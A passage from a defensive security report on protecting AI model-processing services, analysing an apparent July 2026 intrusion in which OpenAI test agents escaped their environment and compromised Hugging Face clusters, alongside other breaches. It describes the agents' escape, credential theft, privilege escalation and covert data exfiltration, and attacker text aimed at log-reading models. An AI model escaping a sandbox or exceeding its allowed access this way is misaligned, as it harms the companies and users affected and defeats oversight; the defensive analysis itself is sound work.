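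Token requests are much noisier because nodes request new tokens for their pods all day. A cluster with 300 pods and one-hour tokens produces at least 7,200 requests daily. A useful rule compares each request with the list of pods on that node and raises an alarm if the node requests a token for a service it doesn't run. Kubernetes should refuse such a request, but the attempt still suggests that somebody else is using the node's identity. If the list of pods is out of date, the rule will also flag ordinary requests for pods that have just started.

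That rule might have missed the token requests in the Hugging Face intrusion, because the intruder asked for tokens belonging to the cluster's storage driver, and storage drivers usually run on every node. But those tokens lasted 24 hours, so a rule that flags unusually long lifetimes could have caught them.

Other patterns need similar comparisons:

| Pattern | Harmless lookalike | How to tell them apart |
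|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses a worker's cloud credentials outside the cluster | The company runs jobs in a second cloud account | Keep a list of the company's own accounts and networks |
| A program reads a secret it has never used | Engineers have just released a new version | Compare the time with the release record |
| The publishing account proposes a change that matches no job | An engineer reruns a failed publication by hand | Make engineers rerun jobs through the central program |
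| One key adds many devices to the private network | The service adds machines at a busy time | Compare the count with the machines the platform started |
| Hundreds of sign-ins fail within ten minutes | A program has an expired password | Check whether the failures affect unrelated systems |
| A package contacts a new site after installation | The package's developers have moved its downloads | Check whether it does the same in other customers' jobs |

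AWS's detection service, GuardDuty, looks for use of a machine's credentials elsewhere. trackr.live points out that GuardDuty learns from the activity it monitors, so it may come to treat continued misuse as normal and stop reporting it. An operator should therefore keep the first alarm open until a person has investigated it, and not assume that the attack is over because the alarms have stopped.

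A detection rule for secret reads would also miss an intruder who controls a node and copies a secret from the files of a program already running there, because the copying sends no request to the cluster. Only the node's own process and file records would show it.

Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that one key added 181 devices to Hugging Face's private network without raising an alarm, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 181 as the number of devices the intruder could reach. If Kaspersky is right, even a simple limit on how many devices one key can add would have detected the attack.

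Kaspersky also criticises Hugging Face for not investigating when, over several days, its defences blocked attempts to make its servers fetch forbidden addresses. Operators often don't follow up on blocked attempts. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but a growing number from the same submitter suggests that somebody is looking for a way in.

Fine-tuning jobs that run customers' own scripts need a different kind of rule. The security company Elastic favours raising alarms based on outcomes, such as a program opening a credentials file or contacting an unusual destination, over trusting everything a known worker process starts. These alarms suit fine-tuning because the operator doesn't need to know what each customer's script normally does.

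Decoy credentials can reveal an attack with very few false alarms. An operator can put a fake token in each converter, with a different serial number for each job and no access to anything. Legitimate programs have no reason to use it, so any attempt to use it almost certainly means that hostile code has read the worker's files and got the token out. The main exception is the operator's own secret scanner, which may test any token it finds. A post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion, summarised by the security training institute SANS, recommends using decoys widely, partly because AI agents can't easily distinguish fake credentials from real ones. But a patient intruder would avoid decoys by using only credentials they have seen working.

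### False alarms at 100,000 jobs a day

If a service runs 100,000 jobs a day, nearly all of them harmless, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people, so in practice people will soon stop checking.

Requiring several signals from the same job sharply reduces false alarms, for example if three rules each flag 1% of harmless jobs and catch 90% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent.

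| The system raises an alarm if | False alarms a day | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen rule matches | 1,000 | 90% |
| Any of the three matches | 2,970 | 99.9% |
| At least two match | 30 | 97% |
| All three match | 0.1 | 73% |

The last row comes from cubing 1%, which gives one harmless job in a million, and cubing 90%, which gives about 73% of attacks. The operator gets one false alarm every ten days but misses more than a quarter of attacks. Requiring two signals looks like a better choice for most services, because it catches more attacks than any single rule and its thirty alarms take about five hours to check.

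Real signals are rarely independent. A new version of PyTorch may cause conversions to start an unfamiliar program, open unfamiliar files and run for longer, so that three rules flag the same harmless jobs. Suppose one rule flags 1% of jobs, another flags 30% of those, and the third flags half of the jobs that both of the others flag. All three then match 150 harmless jobs a day, 1,500 times the number predicted in the table.

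Rules can also miss the same attacks, for instance if they all depend on one log whose collector has failed. If the same 10% of attacks evade all three rules, every combination in the table catches 90%. The strictest combination then catches more attacks than the table predicts, but no rule catches an attack that another has missed.

It helps to draw signals from different sources, such as the host's process records, the proxy and the code repository. OpenAI lists independence between prevention, detection and mitigation controls among the security lessons of the July incident. An operator should also run new rules on a month of ordinary jobs and count how often they match together, because multiplying their separate error rates can give a badly wrong estimate.

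An attacker may spread the steps over several jobs, so the operator has to look for all three signals anywhere in a customer's day, which also raises the number of false alarms. If the 100,000 jobs come from 5,000 customers with 20 jobs each, each rule has an 18% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of a customer's jobs. Even if the rules are independent, all three will match for about 0.6% of customers. That means 30 false alarms a day, compared with 0.1 when all three must match on the same job.

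Large customers make this worse. With 500 customers who each submit 200 jobs, the system would wrongly flag about 325 of them every day.

More precise rules greatly reduce false alarms. If each rule flags only 0.1% of harmless jobs, the service with 5,000 customers gets about one false alarm every 26 days. The operator can also require the signals to occur within an hour or in a plausible order. Requiring one particular order cuts false alarms to roughly a sixth, but an attacker who works in a different order will escape notice.

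A company that runs 200 jobs a day doesn't need most of this. With a rule that wrongly flags 1% of jobs, it would get about two false alarms a day, few enough for an engineer to read.

### Did correlation work at Hugging Face?

Hugging Face published two accounts of the July 2026 intrusion, and they seem to disagree about how it was detected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from July 16, reports that a language model separated real signals from routine noise in the company's security records, and that correlating those signals "flagged the compromise".

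Hugging Face's longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27. noze takes it to mean that nobody correlated the signals from several security tools during the attack. trackr.live and Kaspersky take it to mean that the system did correlate the activity but failed to alert staff, and trackr.live adds that the system didn't raise the alert's severity either.

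Both accounts are probably right. The software seems to have linked the signals but rated the result too low to page anyone, so the staff on call didn't see how the signals fit together while the attack was under way. Even noze says that the severity rating wasn't raised as it should have been. The July 16 account also lists a repair to the alert system, which now pages someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week. The account doesn't say when correlation flagged the attack, so outsiders can't calculate how long the finding went unaddressed.

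The wait was harmful because much of the attack took place over a weekend. The intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without outside help. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to on July 20.

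SANS reports that the intruder's early exploration also appeared as low-confidence probes, each too minor to escalate. A system that combines minor signals therefore has to rate the combination higher than any of its parts. Otherwise, five minor signals will still produce a minor alarm.

The alarm then has to reach somebody. OpenNMS (2026), which makes network-monitoring software, recommends sending alarms to a tool the team already uses all day and limiting them to ones people trust, even if coverage is incomplete. Kaspersky recommends drills at night and on weekends. For example, an operator can have a test job set off a realistic combination of signals at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, then measure how long an engineer takes to respond.

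### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. The busiest day, Saturday, July 11, had 7,677 actions, or about five a minute.

The record of these actions comes from the agent's own logs on an outside code sandbox, according to a passage from Hugging Face's timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's detection software would therefore not have had this record during the attack. It could not have detected some of the actions at all, since noze counts 3,779 on July 9, when the agent was escaping from OpenAI's test environment and setting up its communications. An operator shouldn't expect its own logs to be as complete, or assume that an intruder will leave such a record.

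Reading thousands of actions by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face used AI agents and finished in hours. It first tried commercial models through their providers' services. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models included Claude Opus and Fable.

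Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Both Hugging Face and the post-mortem that SANS summarises recommend choosing and testing a local model before an incident. This probably costs a large operator much less than a delayed investigation would. A small operator could at least keep the model's files and instructions ready and, when needed, rent a machine to run it on.

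The model helped decode messages that the intruder had compressed and scrambled. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets they contained, and that investigators found the rest after working out the scrambling key. An operator who shortens long, unreadable strings in logs to save storage could lose such evidence.

Some of the evidence was misleading because the agent had scattered code from its test exercises around the systems, and investigators couldn't tell it from real rootkits (hidden programs that keep an intruder in control). Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images instead of trying to determine whether each suspected rootkit was real (SANS recommends the same approach). Records from outside the intruder's control are more reliable. Hugging Face used its own network records to rule out bulk copying of an internal database,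 which would not have been possible with an intruder's incomplete log.

Two months later, outside researchers decoded over 80,000 attack payloads from public links that Hugging Face hadn't known about, though the company said it already had copies of those payloads (Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*).

A model that reads logs may read text written by an attacker, which could include instructions to ignore the attack. The operator should let the model raise an alarm's severity but never lower it below the level set by fixed rules. The model needs only read access to the logs, so an attacker who misleads it gains little else.

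### Automatic shutdown

An automatic response is much faster than a human one. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the intruder took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from a first foothold to full control of cluster nodes. Someone paged within 15 minutes would have had time to intervene. But the intruder later took over two clusters within one second, too quickly for any person to act.

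Speed is useful only if the response does little harm when the alarm is false. Kaspersky suggests temporary blocks or rate limits for a user or system that produces an abnormal number of errors. Other responses cost more:

| Response | Suitable trigger | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the converted model before publication | One unusual signal | The customer waits for a check |
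| Stop the job and refuse new tokens for it | Two signals from different logs | A conversion restarts, or a training run loses up to two hours |
| Suspend the customer's account | Several of the customer's jobs show linked signals | All of the customer's jobs stop |
| Disconnect the node and cancel its credentials | A sign that code has left its sandbox | Every job on the node restarts |
| Stop the whole service | Use of a decoy that only the central program holds, or a person's decision | About 4,200 jobs wait for each hour of shutdown |

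With two signals and the false-alarm rates in the earlier table, the system would wrongly stop 30 conversions a day. If each takes a minute to repeat, that wastes half an hour of machine time a day. Stopping the whole service on a false alarm is far worse, because even one false alarm every ten days, with an hour's shutdown each time, would take the service down for about 36 hours a year.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the attacker's programs restarted themselves across eleven nodes, so deleting individual pods would not have removed them. Once an intruder may have reached a node, the platform has to disconnect the node and revoke its credentials at the same time. Otherwise, the intruder may use the remaining access to get back in.

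Attackers can also trigger automatic responses on purpose. If the platform blocks every file in a suspicious job, an attacker could submit a popular model alongside a hostile one and get both blocked for everybody. Suspending the account that submitted the job is safer. The system that stops jobs should be able only to stop them and cancel credentials. If it could also start jobs or read customers' files, it would be a valuable target itself.

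A person should normally decide whether to stop the whole service, and needs the authority to do so without waiting for a manager. The post-mortem that SANS summarises recommends naming a human owner for each of a company's AI agents and agreeing in advance who may shut it down. A model-processing service can apply this to its clusters by giving the on-call engineer written permission to disconnect them at any hour, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

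## How have these controls fared in real intrusions?

Intruders have taken over Hugging Face's workers at least twice and reached other systems through access the workers didn't need. Researchers at Wiz did this in an authorised test in 2024, and an unauthorised intruder got much further in July 2026. Several controls that could have stopped them were missing or too loose, though a few others worked. A series of breaches at other AI companies in October 2026 is harder to interpret because most of the companies have published little about the causes.

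### The 2024 test

Hugging Face lets people try a model on its website without downloading it, so its servers have to load whatever users upload. Wiz's researchers copied GPT-2, changed its pickle file to run their code, and uploaded the result as a private model. When they asked the model for a prediction, the code ran. Hugging Face already scanned uploaded pickles and labelled the dangerous ones, but it ran them anyway because so many users still relied on the format.

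The code ran in a pod on AWS's Kubernetes service. The researchers could reach the node's metadata service from the pod, take the node's credentials and exchange them for a token that identified them to the cluster as the node. The exchange required the cluster's name, which they tried to guess without success. But the node's role let them list the account's machines, and a label on those machines contained the name. Both the access to the metadata service and the permission to list machines came from common default settings.

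Using the node's identity, the researchers could list the cluster's pods and read the secrets attached to their own pod. They stopped there, but they had shown that a real attacker could have spread further, possibly to other customers' private models. Wiz advised using the newer version of AWS's metadata service and limiting its replies to one network hop. With those settings, the hostile model would still have run, but only with its own pod's access.

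The researchers found a separate weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting users' applications. Users supply the instructions for building their application's container image. The finished application ran in a restrictive environment, so the researchers put their code in the build instructions instead. The build job could connect to an internal image store that many customers shared and read or replace any image there. An attacker could have used this access to add code to other people's applications.

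Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal image stores and limiting who can reach them. A build job only needs to write one image, so its credential can be limited to that image, just as a publisher's token can be limited to a single repository.

CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* quotes Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, as saying that "isolation is the key" to preventing such attacks. But a stronger sandbox alone wouldn't have fixed either weakness. In the steps Wiz describes, the researchers got out by sending requests to services that should have refused them, and they could have done the same from a virtual machine with the same network access. Wiz has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells cloud-security software and Hugging Face adopted some of it after the test.

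### July 2026: from a dataset to the code repositories

The intruders in July 2026 were OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test. They had escaped from their test environment through its package proxy and were looking for the test's answers. Most of what outsiders know comes from the two companies involved, OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike help check its main findings, but noze points out that Hugging Face's timeline has no independent forensic confirmation.

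The models ran as agents in many separate test runs and shared what they found. According to OpenAI, on July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed uploads and passed them to the others. The credentials probably weren't essential, because anyone can open an account and upload a dataset, but they saved the agents some work. They would have been useless if their owners had set them to expire.

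#### The dataset worker

Hugging Face displays the first rows of many datasets on its website, so its worker processes regularly open datasets from strangers. On July 11, an agent published a dataset that directed a worker to files on the worker's own disk. The worker read them and returned their contents as if they were rows of data. One file listed the worker's environment variables, which included production credentials.

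An allowlist restricted where datasets could load data from, but noze explains that it covered only remote addresses, not local paths. Stricter network rules wouldn't have prevented this leak either, because the website's own preview delivered the secrets to the agent. The split recommended earlier for conversion was missing here, and it would have left the worker with no credentials to leak.

Later that day, the agents ran their own commands by exploiting another flaw, in how the worker handled templates in a dataset's configuration. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers. The workers ran in pods, the lightest common form of isolation, and the pods had access to secrets and the internal network. Kaspersky's criticism that Hugging Face processed datasets without a sandbox or adequate isolation is less precise, because pods provide some isolation.

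Hugging Face's first disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code. The later accounts agree that the first flaw only let the agents read files. Blocking unfamiliar programs on the worker therefore wouldn't have stopped the agents from exploiting it.

The agents controlled these workers partly through Hugging Face. Every five seconds, a script on each worker checked a public dataset for new commands and uploaded the results to the same dataset. A dataset worker needs to reach Hugging Face, so a rule that allows connections by site name would have permitted this traffic. A proxy that let each job read only its own input would have blocked both the commands and the uploads. Some direct connections to other sites failed, but noze reports that the agents then relayed their traffic through an application hosted on Hugging Face.

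#### The node

The workers could reach the metadata service, so the agents could obtain the node's temporary credentials. One agent used these to read information about the node and its pod, then tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its secrets. The cluster denied these requests because Kubernetes restricts a node's identity to the node itself and the pods on it.

Another agent got around it by requesting tokens for other programs on the node, which a node is normally allowed to do. One of the pods there had extensive access to the host machine. The agent entered that pod and became root on the node.

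Running the dataset workers on their own nodes would have helped only if no powerful pods also ran there. Many clusters run a few such pods on every node, for example to attach storage, so an operator may not be able to avoid them. Blocking access to the metadata service is easier and would have kept the agents from obtaining the node's identity at the start.

#### The cluster's secrets

The agents then collected credentials for several clouds, the company's private network, its code repositories and its internal messaging service. Kaspersky reports that a single Kubernetes secret, the object in which a cluster stores sensitive values, contained 136 keys. Kubernetes grants access to a secret as a whole, so any program that needed one of those keys could read all 136. Splitting the keys into separate secrets would have taken some work but no new software.

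The cluster's secrets also included the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so the agents could create valid tokens. On July 12, an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. noze reports that the agents' tokens were short-lived, but this gave no protection because the agents could sign new ones while they had the key. The cloud key service recommended earlier would have stopped the agents from copying the key.

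#### Several clusters

Late on July 11, the agents found a credential belonging to a connector, a program that links clusters to a central access tool. Hugging Face had used the same credential for several clusters, and a setup error had put the connector's account in Kubernetes' built-in administrator group. The connector also returned a list of about 54 clusters and other Kubernetes destinations.

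The accounts differ on how much control this gave the agents. noze reports administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI confirms access equivalent to an administrator's on one, and says the agent used it to read an inventory. It also reports that agents created pods in two connected clusters, and that at least one pod had full access to the machine it ran on. In both accounts, the agents moved well beyond the cluster where they started. OpenAI says this took less than 13 hours after code first ran on a worker.

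The shared credential probably did more than any other weakness to let this intrusion spread. With a separate credential for each cluster, the agents would have had to find a new way into each one. A strong sandbox around the connector wouldn't have reduced its account's privileges.

#### The code repositories

Hugging Face required both a credential and a connection from its private network to access its code repositories. The agents used a stolen key to connect an outside machine to that network, then downloaded four private repositories. The network restriction failed because the cluster the agents had entered held a key to the network.

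They also had the credentials of an application that could change code and open pull requests. On July 13 they used this access to alter a private repository, open a draft pull request and start the company's automated build system. Nobody merged the change or released anything from it.

*Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the software company ZenML, says that execution policies blocked the malicious changes. These policies limit what the build system will run. But OpenAI reports that the build system ran once for the pull request and sent a signal to the network. Both accounts can be true if the policies stopped the agents from changing the build scripts but let the system run a build on the proposed code. noze reports that investigators found no unauthorised changes to the build workflows, which fits this explanation.

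If so, the policy prevented the more serious attack, because altered build scripts could have collected the build system's own credentials or changed what it published. Hostile code still ran briefly on the build system. A build job that handles unreviewed code therefore needs the same treatment as a converter, with no publishing credentials and as little network access as possible.

### What the agents took and what Hugging Face repaired

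Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that its published packages and container images were clean. According to noze, the intruder is confirmed to have accessed five datasets, all with solutions to cybersecurity tests. The agents also read an internal database without writing to it, and saw records of what people had searched for in datasets.

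noze concludes that customers' data was unaffected. OpenAI's report makes that conclusion less certain, because the 731 MB file came from a user's account. The file was test material, so Hugging Face may have counted it among the five datasets.

The damage was small partly because of what the agents were looking for. They had administrator access and permission to change code, and an attacker who wanted to tamper with popular models could probably have done much more with that access. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence that the remaining controls would have protected those models.

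Limiting outbound bandwidth wouldn't have helped much either. At 100 megabits a second, the 731 MB file would take about a minute to send. The agents also encrypted another private archive (16 MB), split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Even at 1 megabit a second, that upload would take about two minutes.

Hugging Face's disclosure and ZenML's longer summary list these repairs:

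| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| A dataset's configuration could run code | Stopped evaluating templates in dataset configurations |
| Workers could reach the metadata service | Blocked it for all pods |
| Several clusters accepted one credential | Gave each cluster its own credential |
| Programs stored long-lived keys | Replaced the keys, even for clusters with no known direct access, and moved more programs to workload identity |
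| Stolen tokens worked from outside machines | Tightened the rules on where requests may come from, and added a tool that flags tokens used elsewhere |
| Intruders could start powerful pods | Tightened the rules on which pods a cluster accepts |

Hugging Face also rebuilt the compromised clusters from scratch. Replacing the keys was just as important, because agents had posted encrypted copies of the cluster's secrets in public repositories, where agents in other test runs downloaded and decrypted them.

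Neither list mentions moving dataset processing into a virtual machine without credentials, though Hugging Face may have done so without announcing it. If it hasn't, another flaw in the software that reads datasets could again let an attacker run code on a worker that holds credentials. The other repairs should make it much harder to get from there to the node or another cluster.

OpenAI strengthened its sandbox after further intrusions on its own systems. On July 19, agents there used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a container and gain root access to the node. In a separate test the same day, another model found signing-key material in a cache that anyone could read. The cleanup after the earlier activity had missed this material, and the model used it to create a new administrator token. OpenAI then required these research workloads to run in small virtual machines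 and initially blocked all their outgoing network access.

### The weaknesses that recurred

In both Hugging Face cases, a pod running an untrusted file could reach the node's metadata service, which is the clearest weakness they share. Wiz recommended a fix in 2024, but noze reports that Hugging Face blocked pods across the whole cluster from reaching the service only after the 2026 intrusion.

Hugging Face may still have followed the advice. Wiz tested the service that runs models, and the July agents entered through the one that reads datasets, so Hugging Face may have fixed the first without checking the second. Companies often fix a weakness only where someone reported it, even when every cluster they run has the same default setting.

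Kaspersky suggests requiring the newer version of the metadata service as one way to keep applications from using the service. In ZenML's account, however, the agents got their credentials from that newer version. It requires an extra request, which makes some attacks harder, but code running on the worker can send that request too. An operator therefore still needs the limit on network hops or a rule that blocks the service's address.

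Wiz found a way into other customers' applications through the image store in 2024, but investigators found Hugging Face's published images unchanged in 2026. OpenAI had a similar weakness. Starting on July 9, an agent used a previously unknown flaw in the company's package proxy to store its own container image under a trusted image's name. Any later job that requested the image by name could have received the agent's version, though OpenAI found no sign that one had. A job that requested the image by its hash would have rejected the substitute.

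### The October 2026 breaches

At least nine companies that provide tools or hosting for AI developers disclosed intrusions in October 2026, according to Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*. By November 3, reports had appeared of three more, at NVIDIA's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. Read and McCarthy, who work for Wiz, summarise what each of the nine companies gave as the cause:

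| Company | Date in October | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Access to credentials |
| Andromeda | 9 | No technical cause, but part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | 14 | Access to credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Access to credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | A "legacy system" |
| Railway | 20 | Intruders gained extra privileges in its build infrastructure (preliminary) |
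| Warp | 23 | Possibly a dependency on an outside vendor |
| CommandCode | 28 | No technical cause, but an attempt at distillation |
| Northflank | 30 | None mentioned |

OpenCode also blamed an attempt at distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That would explain why someone wanted keys to AI models, but not how they got them.

"Access to credentials" is also vague. An intruder might find a credential in public code, steal it from an employee's laptop or take it from a compute worker, and each of these needs a different defence. None of the causes in the table is a hostile model or dataset, so we can learn little from these breaches about how well sandboxes work.

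Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or software package linking the incidents, and no one had established whether the same people were behind them. Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of an "agent swarm", but most companies were still investigating and had released few technical details. Zeabur had published a full account and announced that it would shut down because of the breach.

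The public reports agree more closely on what the intruders wanted. The intruders searched for customers' environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI services. The token for Hugging Face's conversion bot was stored in an environment variable in 2024, and production credentials were stored in the environment variables of the company's dataset workers in 2026. Developers like environment variables because nearly every program can read them, but an intruder who gets into a program can read them too.

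The evidence is firmer for two corporate keys stolen from one of these companies, because Wiz could see how they were used. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody tested both with a single request to a model on AWS. For several days after that, each key was used for only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently by a program checking whether it still worked.

Four days after the test, the thief began using one key heavily. Over the next 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 requests, or more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The requests stopped when somebody dealt with the key. The key worked in every AWS region that offers these models, so the thief could spread requests across regions and avoid most of the limits on each one.

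A key that lasted an hour would still have worked for the first test, but would have expired about four days before the 800,000 requests. If the customer had restricted the key to one region and a few models, the thief would have hit AWS's rate limits sooner. A spending limit would have capped the bill however long the key lasted.

Short lifetimes look more useful in this case than in the July intrusion. The July agents used credentials within minutes or hours and could get new ones from inside the network, while the October thief, or whoever bought the key, waited. An operator can't know in advance which kind of attacker will come, but customers' keys to AI services are easy to sell, so many stolen keys will probably pass between several people before anyone uses them heavily.

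Other reports of losses are less certain. According to social media posts, thieves used keys stored on Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, and OpenCode's customers received bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### Ordinary failures or a new kind of attacker?

Many security engineers see the July intrusion as a collection of ordinary mistakes. Horatau makes this argument mainly about OpenAI's test environment, where supposedly isolated agents shared a credential and a service connected to the internet. noze makes it about Hugging Face, blaming the shared administrator account, the readable signing key and the network key left in a worker's environment. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Hugging Face itself judged that the weaknesses were familiar and that a skilled human could have found them.

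The 2024 test supports this view. Wiz's researchers used a hostile file to obtain the node's identity without AI agents, following a checklist they had written for AWS clusters. They had included the same step in a public training game before testing Hugging Face. The necessary fixes are also old. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that programs use.

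Some ordinary weaknesses become more dangerous when attackers can try them with little effort. Kaspersky compares a human who tests five ways in with an agent that tests five hundred, and warns that companies may now need to address problems they had put off as possible but impractical to exploit. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.5% with five attempts and about 92% with five hundred.

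The calculation probably exaggerates the advantage, because real attempts aren't independent. If a converter has no network card, its five-hundredth attempt to send data over the network will fail for the same reason as its first. More attempts help an attacker most where the defence relies on luck, obscurity or tedium. For example, a program can keep trying to exploit the brief gap between two download requests in Diffusers long after a person might have given up.

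The July agents also used some unusual methods. They found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package proxy and combined several public services to send data out, in one case by hiding it in a screenshot. According to ZenML, most of their thousands of actions achieved nothing. A human team could have tried as many, but would have needed far more time and a strong reason to do so.

Speed is a weaker argument for treating AI agents as a new kind of threat, because some ransomware gangs already take over a company within hours without AI, according to Kaspersky. The October breaches don't settle the question either, since nobody has shown that any of them required agents. A company that has just lost its customers' keys also has some reason to describe its attacker as exceptional.

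The engineers who blame ordinary mistakes are right about what Hugging Face needed to fix. Automated attacks mostly change how long such mistakes can safely go unfixed and which protections are worth funding. An operator who has relied on attacks being too fiddly or tedious to carry out should now prefer controls that remove the access altogether, such as blocking the metadata address or running workers without credentials.

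An opinion article in SC Media argues that defenders should use AI to attack their own sandboxes and data-processing systems before somebody else does. This seems sensible for a large operator, provided the test agents are well confined. A smaller operator can start with two of noze's questions, which it can answer without AI: whether its pods can reach the metadata service, and which accounts in its clusters belong to the administrator group.

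## What do governments, standards bodies and AI companies ask for?

Official guidance recommends most of the five controls, but very little of it is binding on a service that processes strangers' files. AI-specific rules mostly protect the weights of the largest models from theft. Few of the documents set numeric targets for engineers.

The broadest guidance is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA), other US agencies and partners in four allied countries published joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely. The EU's AI Act sets security duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. RAND, a US research organization, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. *Pacing model development in an era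 of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI tightened the rules for its own research systems after the July 2026 intrusion.

| Text | Credentials | Network | Sandbox | Disposal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Only the access that a user or process needs | Block by default, allow by exception | A confined machine for untrusted programs | Components end after each session or at a set interval | Join audit records from different stores |
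| NSA guidance | Strict access rules based on roles or attributes | Firewalls with allowlists | Hardened containers or virtual machines | Automatic, permanent deletion of models and keys once a process that exposes them ends | Logs of inputs, outputs and errors, with automatic alerts |
| EU code of practice | Access to weights only for people and software that need it | Limits on how fast interfaces can release data | Sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out | Decrypted weights only in temporary memory | Intrusion detection on company networks and devices |
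| RAND's priority measures | Fewer people with access to weights | Interfaces hardened against copying weights out | Hardware that protects weights in use | No specific rule | Monitoring of the systems that hold weights |
| OpenAI's rules | Fewer standing privileges | No internet access during frontier training | Stronger isolation for untrusted code | Fewer shared services | Monitoring of models' activity and better log collection |

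### Who has to comply?

US law requires federal agencies to apply NIST's catalogue to most of their systems, and companies that sell cloud services to those agencies usually have to follow it too. It is voluntary for other companies.

NIST sets three baselines of controls, for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm. The moderate and high baselines include least privilege and default deny. But none includes the control for destroying components after use or the one for confining programs from unreliable sources to an isolated machine. Unless its staff chose to add those controls, an agency could therefore meet the high baseline and still open pickle files from strangers on a permanent server.

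The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 8.4 × 10^22 calculations, at roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. This is less than 1% of that threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Few customers of a fine-tuning service will use nearly that much, and a service that only converts models would not normally count as a provider.

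Providers can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the models that the Act covers and uses the law's computation thresholds. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* is based on what a model can do, and requires safeguards during development once the model reaches the "Critical" level.

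The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies added dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
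|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

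The January standards are internal, so each company can decide how strict they are. One might require a virtual machine for every untrusted file, while another might write a page of general principles. Stan's list of commitments doesn't mention credentials, networks or sandboxes. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Accord's principles include controls for monitoring capabilities, which suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly about what models can do.

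The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Hugging Face, whose workers the July agents took over, did not sign, and neither did any of the nine companies in Read and McCarthy's list of October breaches.

### Weights or strangers' files?

The AI-specific texts focus on protecting model weights, and RAND's security levels show this most clearly. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a company should be able to keep away from its weights. The attacker budgets below are rough upper limits for one operation.

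| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people for a year | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | A thousand people for years | $1 billion |

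This scale helps a company choose how much to spend on guarding secret weights. It is much less useful to a public conversion service, because anyone can already download most of the models the service handles. An attacker would gain more by altering the models the service publishes or by stealing its customers' keys. A service could guard its few private models at level 4 and still open strangers' datasets on workers that hold production credentials.

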